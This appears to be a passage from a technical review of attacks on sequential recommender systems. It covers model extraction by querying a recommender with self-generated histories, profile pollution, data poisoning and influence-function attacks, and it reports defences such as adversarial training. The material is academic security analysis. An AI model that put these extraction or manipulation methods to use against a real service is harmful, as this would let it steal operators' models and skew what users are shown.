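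The importance of the last item may also explain an apparent disagreement about Amazon data. Hidasi and Czapp replaced GRU4Rec's recurrent layer with an ordinary feedforward layer, tuned both versions separately, and found that sequence modelling was unimportant on the Amazon and Yelp datasets. Klenitskiy and colleagues later found that shuffling caused a substantial loss on Beauty. GRU4Rec processes one item at a time, so without its recurrent memory it presumably predicts from the last item alone. If that item carries most of the useful information, this version would still do well on Beauty, but a full shuffle would hurt performance because it usually changes the last item.

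### Recommenders built on language models

The evidence on order in language-model recommenders is thinner. *Lost in Sequence* (2025) compares models trained on shuffled histories with models trained on histories in their original order, and tests both on unshuffled histories. Shuffling made little difference to the accuracy of the recommenders built on large language models. Shuffling the training histories is a closer test of data poisoning than shuffling the run-time input, because it changes what the model learns. However, the models had to pick the true item from only 20 or 100 candidates, and a user's general tastes may be enough to do that.

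*Reasoning to Rank* (2026) shuffles the run-time histories of a language-model ranker on a Video Games dataset. Average NDCG@10 barely changed for the ranker, SASRec or BERT4Rec, but the ranker's results varied much more from one shuffle to another. The real order did not always give the best result. The ranker evidently responds to order, though partly because a language model treats text differently depending on its position in the prompt. An attacker might exploit that sensitivity, but it would come from how the system presents the history to the model, not from next-item training on purchases.

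The SASRec result is hard to reconcile with the sharp losses that Kozaki and colleagues report for full shuffles on sparse datasets. Differences in filtering could explain the discrepancy, since they changed the results for Amazon Games so much.

### The datasets in attack experiments

Yue and colleagues ran their attacks on MovieLens-1M, Steam and Amazon Beauty. The shuffling studies suggest that SASRec uses order differently on each. On Steam it hardly depends on order. On Beauty it depends heavily on which item came last and very little on the order of the others. On MovieLens-1M it depends on both, but the order in that dataset probably comes in part from the website's own recommendations.

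These descriptions may not fit the attack experiments exactly. Yue and colleagues used a version of Beauty with about 54,000 items, while Kozaki and colleagues filtered theirs down to about 12,000, and SASRec may not use order in the same way on both.

A successful attack on a sequential recommender may not be good evidence that order creates a vulnerability, because the same attack might work on a simpler model. Suppose that in a poisoning attack on Steam, fake accounts play game A and then the target T, and after retraining, SASRec recommends T to real users who have played A. SASRec may only have learned that A and T go together, which a static item-similarity model could learn from the same accounts. In a profile pollution attack, the attacker might add several games to the end of a user's history. T may then rise in that user's recommendations because the added games are recent and resemble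 T. A model that averaged the vectors of past items, with extra weight on the newest, would also rank T higher.

The order of the fake data can still matter even if the real data has weak order. Under next-item training, the effect of a fake history depends on whether A or T comes first. Fake histories can also be far more consistent than real ones. If every fake account plays A and then T, a model might learn that transition even when real users show few regular patterns.

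### The same attack with its items shuffled

The shuffling studies measure accuracy on real users' choices, not the success of an attack. To test an attack, researchers would shuffle only its fake histories, as the previous section suggested, and compare its success with that of the original attack. For matrix factorisation trained on a binary matrix, the two versions are identical, so any difference in the results would show how much they vary by chance.

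Shuffling the alternating histories that Yue and colleagues use for poisoning would be a good test of whether the attack depends on item order. In a 50-item history of this kind, shuffling barely changes how often the target is the next-item label, from 24 times to 24.5 on average. But the item directly before the target is always a different item in the original history, while after shuffling it is the target itself in about 12 of those cases. Shuffling should therefore clearly weaken the attack if it depends on transitions from other items to the target, but make little difference if the attack works because the target is a label so often. The data pipeline would have to keep consecutive repeats, which Klenitskiy and colleagues and Kozaki and colleagues remove.

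Breaking down the results by real users' histories would also help. Suppose fake accounts link item A to T. If T rose only among users whose last item is A, that would point to a transition from A, or to co-occurrence combined with recency. If shuffling the fake histories then removed most of the rise, the transition would be the better explanation. An equal rise among users with A anywhere in their history would suggest co-occurrence. If T rose for everyone, the attack would mainly have made T look popular.

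For profile pollution, researchers can leave the trained model alone and rearrange only the items that the attacker adds. They could compare three arrangements:

- the added items at the end of the history, in the attacker's order
- the added items at the end, with the last one fixed and the others shuffled
- the added items scattered at random through the history

If the first arrangement promotes the target much more than the second, the attack depends on the order of the added items. If the first two work equally well and the third fails, recency is the likely explanation. If all three work, the attack depends only on which items are added. Each comparison would need many random shuffles, because a single shuffle of a short history can leave much of the order intact.

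Steam would be a useful dataset for these tests because SASRec uses order so little there. Researchers would also need a dataset with strong order that doesn't come from a rating website. MegaMarket, which records shopping, looks suitable because shuffling cut both models' accuracy by about half there.

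## Copying a recommender by feeding its own recommendations back to it

To copy a recommender, an attacker needs histories to send to it. Yue and colleagues assumed the attacker has no customer data or popularity figures, so their method builds the histories from the recommendations of the system under attack, called the victim.

### The query loop

In the outdoor shop, the attacker picks a random product, such as the tent, and asks for recommendations for someone whose history is just that product. The shop returns its top 100 products. The attacker samples one, such as the stove, adds it to the history and asks again with "tent, stove". The attacker repeats this until the history reaches a set length, and keeps every list. Sampling makes the histories more varied than always taking the top item. Yue and colleagues found that it made little difference whether the sampling favoured items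 near the top of the list.

They compared these self-generated histories with random ones, whose items are drawn uniformly from the catalogue. In both cases the victim returns a list of recommendations after each item, so the two methods differ only in the histories used as queries.

The main experiments used a budget of 5,000 histories, each with 200 items on MovieLens-1M and 50 on Steam and Amazon Beauty. This budget counts a whole history as one unit, but the recommender returns a list after nearly every item. The 5,000 histories therefore produce about a million lists on MovieLens-1M, roughly as many as the dataset has ratings, and about 250,000 on each of the other two datasets.

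Yue and colleagues linked this loop to autoregressive training by analogy with language models, which produce plausible text one word at a time. But the loop also works on an item-similarity model that ignores the order of items, as in the earlier example of the tent and the stove.

### Training the copy

The surrogate model learns from every prefix of every history. Since the victim returns a ranking without scores, the surrogate can't simply match its probabilities. It learns from a ranking loss instead, which for one list of k items is

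L = 1/(k − 1) · Σ_{i=1}^{k−1} max(0, s_{i+1} − s_i + λ₁) + 1/k · Σ_{i=1}^{k} max(0, n_i − s_i + λ₂)

Here s_i is the surrogate's score for the item the victim ranked i-th, n_i is its score for an item drawn at random from the catalogue, and λ₁ and λ₂ are margins.

The first sum trains the surrogate to reproduce the order of the list. It falls to zero once every item outscores the next one by at least λ₁. The second sum trains the surrogate to separate listed items from the rest, by pushing their scores at least λ₂ above those of the random items. Without it, a surrogate could put the 100 listed items in perfect order and still rank thousands of other items above them.

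For example, suppose the shop's list is stove, gas canister, lantern, and the surrogate scores them 2.0, 1.8 and 1.9. Three random products score 0.4, 1.2 and 1.7. With the margins used for Steam, λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1, the first part of the loss is the average of 0.3 and 0.6, or 0.45. The second part is the average of 0, 0.4 and 0.8, or 0.4. Training therefore raises the gas canister's score relative to the lantern's, which the surrogate wrongly scores higher, and widens the gap between the listed and random products.

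This loss doesn't depend on how the victim was trained. It does not train the surrogate to predict the next sampled item, and it would work equally well on lists from an autoencoder.

### How closely the copies agreed

Yue and colleagues measured the similarity between a victim and its copy with Agreement@10:

Agreement@10 = |B₁₀ ∩ W₁₀| / 10

B₁₀ and W₁₀ are the victim's and the surrogate's top ten items for the same user. If the two lists share six items, the agreement is 0.6, whatever order the items are in. Agreement differs from accuracy, which is how well a model predicts what people choose next. On MovieLens-1M, a copy of NARM made from random histories was almost as accurate as NARM, with a hit rate of 0.809 against 0.820, but their agreement was only 0.605, so about four in ten of the copy's recommendations were different.

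The lists probably come from the whole catalogue, although the paper describes an evaluation that ranks 101 candidates. If the lists came from those 101, two unrelated models would agree on about 10% of their top ten by chance. One of the published values is 0.043, which is below that level but plausible for the whole catalogue, where chance agreement is close to zero.

Agreement averaged 0.452 with random histories and 0.574 with self-generated ones across the nine combinations of model and dataset. Each cell below lists agreement for the two kinds of history in the same order.

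| Dataset | NARM | SASRec | BERT4Rec |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 0.605 → 0.747 | 0.516 → 0.662 | 0.488 → 0.593 |
| Steam | 0.642 → 0.722 | 0.556 → 0.702 | 0.490 → 0.667 |
| Amazon Beauty | 0.511 → 0.425 | 0.213 → 0.357 | 0.043 → 0.291 |

Self-generated histories helped most against BERT4Rec, whose training is not autoregressive. They raised agreement by 0.177 on average for BERT4Rec, compared with 0.145 for SASRec and 0.045 for NARM. On Beauty, they made NARM harder to copy. If autoregressive training were the reason these histories work, they should have helped most against NARM and SASRec, which are trained that way.

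BERT4Rec's lead comes mostly from Beauty, where its copy started from almost nothing. On the other two datasets, the average gains were 0.141 for BERT4Rec, 0.146 for SASRec and 0.111 for NARM, so the two Transformer models gained about the same amount. BERT4Rec is also an imperfect test, because some of its training examples hide only the last item, which resembles next-item training. Still, the table shows no sign that the loop depends on a fully autoregressive victim.

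The level of agreement seems to point the other way, since BERT4Rec had the lowest average even with self-generated histories, at 0.517, compared with 0.574 for SASRec and 0.631 for NARM. But each copy had the same design as its victim, so BERT4Rec's low score may simply reflect that it learns poorly in this setting. When Yue and colleagues tried every pairing of designs, copies built on NARM had an average agreement of 0.597 across all the victims, compared with 0.548 for SASRec and 0.471 for BERT4Rec.

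Agreement also depends heavily on the data. When Beauty was filtered to keep only users and items with at least five interactions, BERT4Rec's agreement was 0.561, nearly twice the original figure and about the same as NARM's 0.559. With a minimum of eight, BERT4Rec reached 0.717 and NARM 0.690. SASRec was higher than both, at 0.651 with the minimum of five and 0.791 with the minimum of eight. SASRec's lead over BERT4Rec is consistent with an effect of autoregressive training, but the models also differ in how their attention works and in how well they learn as surrogates.

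### Plausible histories and wide coverage

Self-generated histories probably help because their items belong together. A random history might contain a tent, a cookery book and a dog lead, which few real customers would buy together. Yue and colleagues noted that the victim's list still suits the last item in such a history, which helps explain why copies trained on random histories recommend fairly accurately. But their training data contains fewer examples of how the victim responds to customers with consistent interests, and the agreement test uses real customers.

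This explanation doesn't involve order, since an autoencoder that ignores order also responds differently to a set of camping gear than to a set of unrelated products. Researchers could test the role of order by shuffling the self-generated histories, collecting new lists for the shuffled versions, and training another surrogate. If the new surrogate agreed with the original recommender as closely as the first one did, plausible combinations of items would be enough to copy it.

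The loop produces plausible histories, but it can only add items that the victim recommends. In *LLM4MEA*, Zhao, Jing and colleagues (2025) found that NARM on Beauty had hardly any new items left to recommend after 50 rounds. Random histories can include any item. In 5,000 random histories of 50 items, each of Beauty's 54,542 items would appear between four and five times on average.

Later repetitions of the 2021 attack gave very different results on this dataset. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 histories in *Sim4Rec*, and Zhao, Jing and colleagues used 5,000. Each cell again gives the agreement for random histories first, then for self-generated ones.

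| Experiment on Amazon Beauty | Histories | NARM | SASRec | BERT4Rec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | 5,000 | 0.511 → 0.425 | 0.213 → 0.357 | 0.043 → 0.291 |
| Wang, Su and colleagues | 1,000 | 0.326 → 0.364 | 0.036 → 0.125 | Not tested |
| Zhao, Jing and colleagues | 5,000 | 0.626 → 0.321 | 0.641 → 0.597 | 0.701 → 0.244 |

The last row reverses the 2021 result for both Transformer models. The gap for BERT4Rec with random histories, 0.043 against 0.701, is far too large to come from the choice of histories, since both experiments used 5,000 of them on the same version of the dataset. The 2021 surrogate may have failed to train properly.

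Zhao, Jing and colleagues also tested Steam and a dataset of Amazon video-game reviews. Self-generated histories did better there, except with BERT4Rec on the game reviews. Across all nine settings, though, random histories had higher average agreement, 0.627 against 0.565. The 2021 advantage of self-generated histories therefore depends on the catalogue, and probably on training details too, rather than being a reliable property of sequential recommenders.

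### Later attacks on sequential models

Zhao, Jing and colleagues replaced the random sampling in the loop with a language model, GPT-4o-mini, that simulates a customer. The model is given the titles of some earlier items and the current recommendations, and chooses what to add to the history. Once the history is long enough, the model also summarises the customer's tastes and uses the summary to keep later choices consistent. It tends to choose items near the top of a list whatever they are, so the method shuffles each list first.

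The full method reached an average agreement of 0.697, but it adds enough random histories to cover an expected 90% of the catalogue. For Beauty, the paper's formula gives about 126,000 random draws, or about half of a budget of 5,000 histories if each has 50 items. Without the random histories, the average was 0.595, below the 0.627 for random histories alone. Much of the improvement over the 2021 method therefore came from covering more of the catalogue.

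Their comparison of generated and real histories supports this. Compared with the 2021 method, the full method reduced the difference between the two by 65% in how often each item appeared, but by only 5% in which pairs of items appeared next to each other. It made a much better copy even though its histories reproduced transitions only slightly more faithfully. However, pair frequencies are hard to match in a large catalogue, so this measure might miss some improvements.

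Sim4Rec addresses the same problem without a language model. Wang, Su and colleagues sample items from the victim's lists, lowering the probability of items that have already appeared many times and halving that of any item already in the current history. They use the sampled histories to train a generator, a small recurrent network that produces new ones. The generator and the surrogate then train against each other. The generator is rewarded for histories on which the surrogate and the victim give different results, and the surrogate is trained on the victim's recommendations for those histories.

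With 1,000 histories on MovieLens-1M, agreement for SASRec was 0.723, compared with 0.502 for the 2021 method and 0.332 for random histories. For NARM, the figures were 0.710, 0.689 and 0.568, in the same order. Removing the initial training on varied histories lowered agreement by an average of 0.147 across settings, and removing the contest between generator and surrogate lowered it by 0.065.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems*, kept the 2021 loop and changed the loss. The old loss gives a swap between places 1 and 2 the same weight as one between places 99 and 100. They added a term that trains the surrogate to spread its probability over the list according to position. With their settings, the first item should get about 6.7 times the probability of the hundredth. On MovieLens-1M,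 they reported that agreement rose from 0.747 to 0.757 for NARM, from 0.662 to 0.724 for SASRec and from 0.581 to 0.631 for BERT4Rec.

Some of these gains are uncertain. In four of the nine settings, including NARM and SASRec on MovieLens-1M, the 2026 paper's figures for the 2021 method are all identical to the original paper's, but the victims' accuracy differs slightly, so the two methods may have copied different trained models. For BERT4Rec on Steam, the 2026 paper lists the 2021 method's agreement as 0.607, while the original lists 0.667. The other three measures match. If 0.607 is a transcription error, the gain is 0.054, not 0.114.

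All three attacks improve on the 2021 method because they use better queries or extract more information from the recommender's responses. None of the three papers tests a static recommender, so they can't show whether the same improvements would work on one.

### Static recommenders that accept only a user ID

A service built on plain matrix factorisation takes a user ID and returns that user's recommendations. An attacker can query any account they control, but to learn what the service would recommend to someone with a tent and a stove in their history, they would have to give an account that history and wait for the system to update the account's vector.

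An attacker can still learn about the shared item vectors from the lists of known accounts. If a user's list has the stove above the gas canister, then w_u · h_stove is larger than w_u · h_gas. Many such comparisons across users restrict what the item vectors can be. They don't reveal the vector of a user whose list the attacker has never seen, but if the attacker has that user's history, they could estimate the user's vector by fold-in on the copied item vectors.

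In *Model Stealing Attack against Recommender System* (2023), Zhu, Fan and colleagues copied static models in roughly this way. They split each dataset's users into two halves, trained the victims on one half and gave the attacker 10% of that half's data. The attacker could query the victim to get its top 50 recommendations for the users in that data. In the strongest version, the attacker had the other half of the dataset as auxiliary data, as a competitor with similar customers might.

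The victims were three static models: matrix factorisation trained with BPR, logistic matrix factorisation, and neural collaborative filtering (NCF), which uses a neural network in place of the inner product. In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues ran the same attacks on three sequential models: SASRec, GRU4Rec and STAMP, an attention model that gives the latest click a special role. This comes close to a controlled comparison of static and sequential models. The MovieLens-1M results below measure agreement over much longer lists than Agreement@10, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

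| Victim | Type | 10% of data | With queries | With queries and auxiliary data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPR matrix factorisation | Static | 0.499 | 0.511 | 0.651 |
| Logistic matrix factorisation | Static | 0.275 | 0.287 | 0.563 |
| NCF | Static | 0.363 | 0.363 | 0.441 |
| SASRec | Sequential | 0.568 | 0.586 | 0.617 |
| GRU4Rec | Sequential | 0.443 | 0.443 | 0.501 |
| STAMP | Sequential | 0.395 | 0.395 | 0.471 |

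Neither sequential nor static models were consistently easier to copy. With data and queries, the sequential models were easier on average, at 0.475 against 0.387. With the auxiliary data added, the static models were slightly easier, at 0.551 against 0.530, and BPR matrix factorisation was the easiest of the six. The differences within each type are larger than the difference between types.

Queries added almost nothing here because the attacker already had real data from a dense dataset. On the sparser Steam dataset, queries raised agreement for BPR matrix factorisation from 0.777 to 0.928.

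Zhu and colleagues also adapted the 2021 attack to the static victims. They left out the self-generated histories, which they considered suitable only for sequential models, and trained the copy only on the known users' lists. The copy's agreement with BPR matrix factorisation on MovieLens-1M was 0.053. The original attack reached 0.513 against SASRec, but it used 30 times as many queries. With five times as many queries as the adapted attack, it also reached 0.053 against SASRec, and with 20 times as many it reached only 0.062. Against GRU4Rec, which also learns from next items, it reached only 0.139 with 30 times as many.

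In *Data-Free Model Extraction for Black-box Recommender Systems via Graph Convolutions*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) used artificial interactions instead of real data to copy LightGCN, a static recommender that computes its vectors from the network of users and the items they interacted with. They report a 17.4% improvement on LightGCN over the earlier attack by Zhu and colleagues, which used partial data and queries. Static recommenders can therefore also be copied without training data, though this result doesn't show whether they are easier or harder to copy than sequential ones.

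### Order-blind models that accept a history

An item-similarity model or an autoencoder can take the same self-generated histories as SASRec, and may be easier to copy. A shop with 1,000 products has about 10¹⁵ possible ordered histories of five different products. A model that ignores order returns the same recommendations for all 120 orderings of each set, so a surrogate has far fewer distinct outputs to learn.

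The simplest item-similarity models reveal even more. They score each item by adding up its similarities to the items in the user's history, so a one-item history returns that item's nearest neighbours. With 1,000 such queries, an attacker would have the top 100 neighbours of every product in the shop.

Longer histories then give information about the size of the similarities. In the earlier example, the boots ranked above the gas canister when the history held only the tent, and below it when the history also held the stove. An attacker who saw only these rankings could infer that the stove's similarity scores favor the canister over the boots by more than the tent's favor the boots over the canister.

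Matrix factorisation behaves in much the same way if the service uses fold-in immediately. In the iALS formula, write M for the part that doesn't depend on the user, α Σ h_j h_jᵀ + λI, with the sum over the whole catalogue. For a history that contains only item i, the score of a candidate c is

score(c) = h_cᵀ M⁻¹ h_i / (1 + h_iᵀ M⁻¹ h_i)

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so the ranking depends only on h_cᵀ M⁻¹ h_i, a fixed similarity between two items. Fold-in therefore lets an attacker query a static model about any item they choose, even though the model seemed to offer only a list per user.

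Conversely, an operator can run SASRec behind a service that accepts only a user ID and reads the history from its own records. To feed recommendations back, an attacker would then have to make every click from a fake account, or about a million clicks for MovieLens-1M in the 2021 set-up. The attack therefore seems to depend mainly on how freely a service lets people choose a history and how quickly it responds, not on autoregressive training.

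One defence changes the recommendation lists instead of the training. When Zhao, Jing and colleagues replaced a tenth of each list from NARM on Beauty with random items, the copy's agreement with NARM fell from 0.639 to 0.448 for their own attack and from 0.626 to 0.356 for random histories. The random items didn't affect the 2021 attack, which had already done poorly there. Zhu and colleagues mixed popular items into the lists of the static recommenders they attacked, which also made the recommenders harder to copy but less accurate.

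Neither Yue and colleagues, the later studies of sequential victims, nor Zhu and colleagues ran the loop on a history model that ignores order. Comparing such a model with a sequential one would require allowing for how well each surrogate learns. Zhao, Jing and colleagues also trained surrogates on a limited sample of the victim's real data, which gives a useful reference point. For BERT4Rec on Beauty, that surrogate reached an agreement of 0.705, almost the same as the 0.701 from random histories, so better queries could hardly have improved the copy. With such a reference for both SASRec and an autoencoder, researchers could compare how much of the gap between random and real histories the loop closes for each.

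## Changing one user's history without retraining the model

An attacker who has copied a recommender can use the copy to plan profile pollution, which means adding a few false items to a real user's history to change that user's recommendations.

Suppose a customer of the outdoor shop has bought five camping items, each with the vector (0.8, 0.2). Malware on the customer's computer adds two cookery books, each with the vector (0.1, 0.9), to the history. The attacker wants to promote a bread knife at (0.2, 0.8), which competes with a sleeping bag at (0.8, 0.3). The effect depends on how the shop turns the history into a user vector.

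| How the shop represents the customer | Score of the bread knife | Score of the sleeping bag |
|---|---|---|
| Any of these methods, before the attack | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Stored vector, not yet updated | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Average of all seven items | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Half the weight on the newest item, half on the average of the rest | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| The same weighting, with the cookery books at the start of the history | 0.39 | 0.64 |

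Plain matrix factorisation uses the user's stored vector, which the shop could update by fold-in after every click or only once a night. An order-blind history model, such as the plain average, responds immediately but gives no more weight to the cookery books than to the camping items.

The bread knife ranks above the sleeping bag only when the newest item is a cookery book and has extra weight. This weighting is a crude stand-in for SASRec. Kozaki and colleagues tested SASRec on several datasets and found that it relies heavily on the last item.

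Changing users' histories has also worked on real services. Xing, Meng and colleagues (2013), in *Take This Personally*, showed that third parties could make a user's browser send requests that added false activity to the user's history. This made chosen YouTube videos, unpopular Amazon products and low-ranking websites in Google Search more visible to that user. The study came out two years before GRU4Rec, and the attack used a simple rule to choose the false activity, without any knowledge of the recommender. Profile pollution therefore doesn't require a copied model or the neural sequential recommenders that came later. The services have had more than a decade to change, so the study doesn't show how vulnerable they are now.

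### Items added to the end of a history

In 2021, Yue and colleagues used the copied model to choose which items to add to the end of a user's history. For each addition, their method starts with the target's vector and shifts it in the direction that raises the target's score on the copy. It then finds real items with vectors similar to the shifted one, tries ten of them on the copy, and keeps the one that gives the target the highest score.

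They added ten items to each history on MovieLens-1M, where the average history has 166 items. They added two on Steam and Amazon Beauty, where the averages are 13 and 9. They then gave the changed histories to the original recommender. The table shows the target's NDCG@10 before and after the attack. Popular targets come from the top 20% of items by popularity and rare ones from the bottom 20%.

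| Dataset | Target | NARM | SASRec | BERT4Rec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | Popular | 0.202 → 0.987 | 0.217 → 0.981 | 0.201 → 0.968 |
| MovieLens-1M | Medium | 0.037 → 0.902 | 0.034 → 0.876 | 0.036 → 0.901 |
| MovieLens-1M | Rare | 0.005 → 0.701 | 0.008 → 0.760 | 0.009 → 0.760 |
| Steam | Popular | 0.313 → 0.850 | 0.327 → 0.745 | 0.311 → 0.714 |
| Steam | Medium | 0.012 → 0.341 | 0.012 → 0.585 | 0.009 → 0.152 |
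| Steam | Rare | 0.000 → 0.017 | 0.000 → 0.160 | 0.000 → 0.000 |
| Amazon Beauty | Popular | 0.261 → 0.650 | 0.246 → 0.825 | 0.260 → 0.521 |
| Amazon Beauty | Medium | 0.023 → 0.106 | 0.030 → 0.556 | 0.027 → 0.105 |
| Amazon Beauty | Rare | 0.002 → 0.001 | 0.009 → 0.557 | 0.002 → 0.010 |

On MovieLens-1M, the three models were about equally vulnerable. The target's average NDCG@10 after the attack, with popularity groups weighted by size, was 0.88 for NARM, 0.87 for SASRec and 0.89 for BERT4Rec. On Steam and Beauty together, it was 0.57 for SASRec, 0.29 for NARM and 0.20 for BERT4Rec. If autoregressive training were the main cause of the vulnerability, NARM's result should have been close to SASRec's, but it was closer to BERT4Rec's.

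Some of these differences come from the quality of the copy. The attack worked better when Yue and colleagues planned it on the original model. For NARM, the attack planned on the copy was 95% as effective on MovieLens-1M as the one planned on the original, but only 66% as effective on Steam and 56% on Beauty. A low score can therefore result from a poor copy rather than from a recommender that is hard to attack.

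The added items can also include the target itself, though not twice in a row, so it can appear up to five times among the ten items added on MovieLens-1M and once among the two added on the other datasets. *Measuring Recency Bias In Sequential Recommendation Systems* (2024) found that sequential models often rank the last item in a history above the item the user chose next. Part of the attack's success may therefore come from models favoring the most recent items in a history. A shop that leaves out items the customer has already viewed would not recommend a target that had been added to the history.

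### Ranking against 100 sampled items

The 2021 scores come from ranking each target against only 100 random items. In *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, Hidasi and Czapp call this kind of sampling a common and severe flaw. If the target ranks R-th in a catalogue of N items, the chance that it makes the top ten in the sampled test is

P = Σ_{i=0}^{9} C(R − 1, i) · C(N − R, 100 − i) / C(N − 1, 100)

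where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and i is the number of sampled items that rank above the target.

In the 2021 version of Beauty, which has 54,542 items, a target ranked 1,000th would have fewer than two sampled items above it on average, so it would almost always make the sampled top ten. A target ranked 5,000th would make it more than half the time, although neither target would appear in a real list of ten.

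NDCG@10 has the same problem. A Beauty target that ranked 1,000th for every user would score about 0.59, higher than the 0.557 for SASRec's rare targets. The actual ranks probably vary, so some users may see the target at the top while others never see it, but the average doesn't show how many users are in each group.

MovieLens-1M has only 3,416 items, so its scores are less inflated. SASRec's popular targets scored 0.981, which is what a target would score if it ranked about third for every user in the full catalogue. Its rare targets scored 0.760, which corresponds to about 30th place. So the attack on popular films would probably have worked in a full ranking too, but the result for rare films is less certain.

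Sampling can also change which model looks most vulnerable. *A Case Study on Sampling Strategies for Evaluating Neural Sequential Item Recommendation* (2021) compared the accuracy of several neural sequential models and found that sampled tests often ordered them differently from full rankings. It didn't test attacks, but sampling could also change the order of NARM, SASRec and BERT4Rec when they are compared by vulnerability.

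### Replacing one or two items

An attacker can also replace items already in a user's history. *Defending Substitution-Based Profile Pollution Attacks on Sequential Recommenders* (Yue, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) tested this with full access to the model instead of a copy.

Their method measures how sharply the loss changes with each item's vector, which is the size of the gradient at that position. It picks the positions with the largest gradients, shifts those vectors in the most harmful direction, and replaces the items with real ones whose vectors are closest to the shifted vectors. Each replacement must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original item. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The method could replace at most two items on MovieLens-1M and one on the other datasets.

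One version of the attack was meant to make the recommendations worse instead of promoting a target item. The table shows its effect on NDCG@10 for the item the user chose next. Locker is a model similar to BERT4Rec that gives more weight to nearby items.

| Dataset | NARM | SASRec | BERT4Rec | Locker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 0.624 → 0.154 | 0.546 → 0.144 | 0.542 → 0.155 | 0.602 → 0.164 |
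| Amazon Beauty | 0.334 → 0.209 | 0.325 → 0.185 | 0.353 → 0.215 | 0.357 → 0.248 |
| Steam | 0.617 → 0.437 | 0.599 → 0.407 | 0.574 → 0.305 | 0.631 → 0.507 |
| MovieLens-20M | 0.770 → 0.630 | 0.762 → 0.640 | 0.760 → 0.636 | 0.760 → 0.653 |
| LastFM | 0.659 → 0.565 | 0.679 → 0.589 | 0.663 → 0.637 | 0.662 → 0.617 |

On MovieLens-1M, where the average history has 165 items, changing two of them removed over 70% of every model's accuracy. A model that averaged the vectors of past items would be much harder to disrupt. If every vector has length 1, a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 means that the old and new vectors are at most 1 apart. Replacing two of 165 items would therefore move the average by at most 2/165, or about 0.012. That might change the order of items with nearly equal scores, but it seems unlikely to cause most of this loss.

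Short histories are easier to disrupt, since replacing one of nine items could move the average by up to 0.11. An autoencoder's output might also change more than a plain average would, because its network can magnify small changes in the input.

Yue, Zeng and colleagues concluded that recommenders are generally more robust on dense datasets, which have many interactions per user and item. On average, recommenders lost 9.5% of their accuracy on LastFM and 37.5% on Beauty. But the study used the same sampled evaluation as the 2021 experiment, which could hide damage in a large catalogue. If the true next item fell from 10th to 500th place among LastFM's 57,638 items, fewer than one of 100 random items would rank above it on average, compared with about 15 after the same fall on MovieLens-1M.

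In the version that promoted a target, SASRec's average NDCG@10 for the target on MovieLens-1M rose from 0.092 to 0.236, and BERT4Rec's from 0.064 to 0.245. Across the five datasets, the average rise was 0.138 for NARM and 0.094 for SASRec, compared with 0.072 for BERT4Rec and 0.062 for Locker. Yue, Zeng and colleagues suggested that autoregressive training may make models more vulnerable by teaching them shortcuts and local patterns. These averages fit that idea, but the accuracy losses fit it less well, because BERT4Rec lost slightly more accuracy than SASRec (32.7% compared with 32.4%).

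### Two defences

Yue, Zeng and colleagues also tested two ways of training a model to resist replacements. One is Dirichlet neighbourhood sampling, which blurs the items in the training histories. For each item, the method finds others with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, together with the neighbours of those items. During training, it replaces half the items in a history with random mixtures of their neighbours:

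e′(i) = Σ_j η_j e(c_j)

where e(c_j) is the vector of neighbour c_j. The weights η_j are positive and add up to 1, and the method draws them from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random proportions. For example, the camping stove might become 60% of another stove, 30% of a kettle and 10% of a gas canister. The label stays the same, so the model learns to make similar predictions when an item changes slightly.

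The other defence, adversarial training, looks for harmful mixtures of items instead of using random ones. It represents each selected item as a list of weights over the whole catalogue, with 1 for the item itself and 0 for everything else. It then changes the weights in three steps, each in the direction that most increases the model's loss, while keeping them positive and adding up to 1. The model trains on both the original and the altered histories.

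Against attacks that reduced accuracy, Dirichlet sampling cut the average change in NDCG@10 by 28.5% and adversarial training cut it by 34.4%. For SASRec on MovieLens-1M, the drop shrank from 0.402 to 0.299 with Dirichlet sampling and to 0.228 with adversarial training. The reduction of over 50% reported in the paper's introduction holds only in some settings. Against attacks that promoted a target, adversarial training reduced the effect by 27% for popular targets, 58% for moderately popular ones and 74% for rare ones.

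Adversarial training had little effect on accuracy when there was no attack. SASRec's average NDCG@10 across the datasets rose from 0.582 to 0.585, and NARM's fell from 0.601 to 0.576.

The defences prepare a model for small changes to existing items, limited by the same similarity threshold as the attack. They may help less against the 2021 attack, which adds new items that need not resemble anything in the history. Neither defence relies on the order of the items, so researchers could also use either one to train an autoencoder.

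### Attacks that need retraining

Some later work also uses the term "profile pollution" for attacks that change the training data and take effect only after retraining. One such attack is INFAttack, which Du, Chen and colleagues introduced in *Precision Profile Pollution Attack on Sequential Recommenders via Influence Function* (2024). It adds one or two items to the end of every user's training history, and the operator then trains the model on the changed histories.

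Retraining the model to test every possible addition would take too long. INFAttack instead uses an influence function, which estimates how a small change in the training data would affect the trained model. To replace history x with x′, it calculates

I = −∇L_target(θ)ᵀ (H + λI_d)⁻¹ ∇[L(x′; θ) − L(x; θ)]

Here θ is the model's parameters, L is the training loss, and L_target is a loss that falls as the model becomes more likely to recommend the target. H describes the curvature of the training loss, and adding λ times the identity matrix I_d to H makes the sum invertible. The last term shows how the new history would push the parameters, the middle term estimates how far they would move, and the first converts that movement into a change in the target's ranking.

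Du and colleagues reported that SASRec's average NDCG@10 for target items rose from 0.065 to 0.302 on MovieLens-1M and from 0.069 to 0.320 on Beauty. BERT4Rec's rose from 0.057 to 0.240 on MovieLens-1M and from 0.064 to 0.182 on Beauty. Rare targets remained difficult to promote. Their NDCG@10 rose from 0.008 to 0.121 for SASRec on MovieLens-1M, but stayed below 0.02 for most other combinations of model and dataset.

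INFAttack did better than the 2022 replacement attack in these tests, but the comparison may be unfair. For Locker, the scores Du and colleagues list for the earlier attack are identical to the 2022 paper's on all five datasets. The 2022 experiments attacked trained models without retraining them, so INFAttack's advantage may partly come from being able to change the training data.

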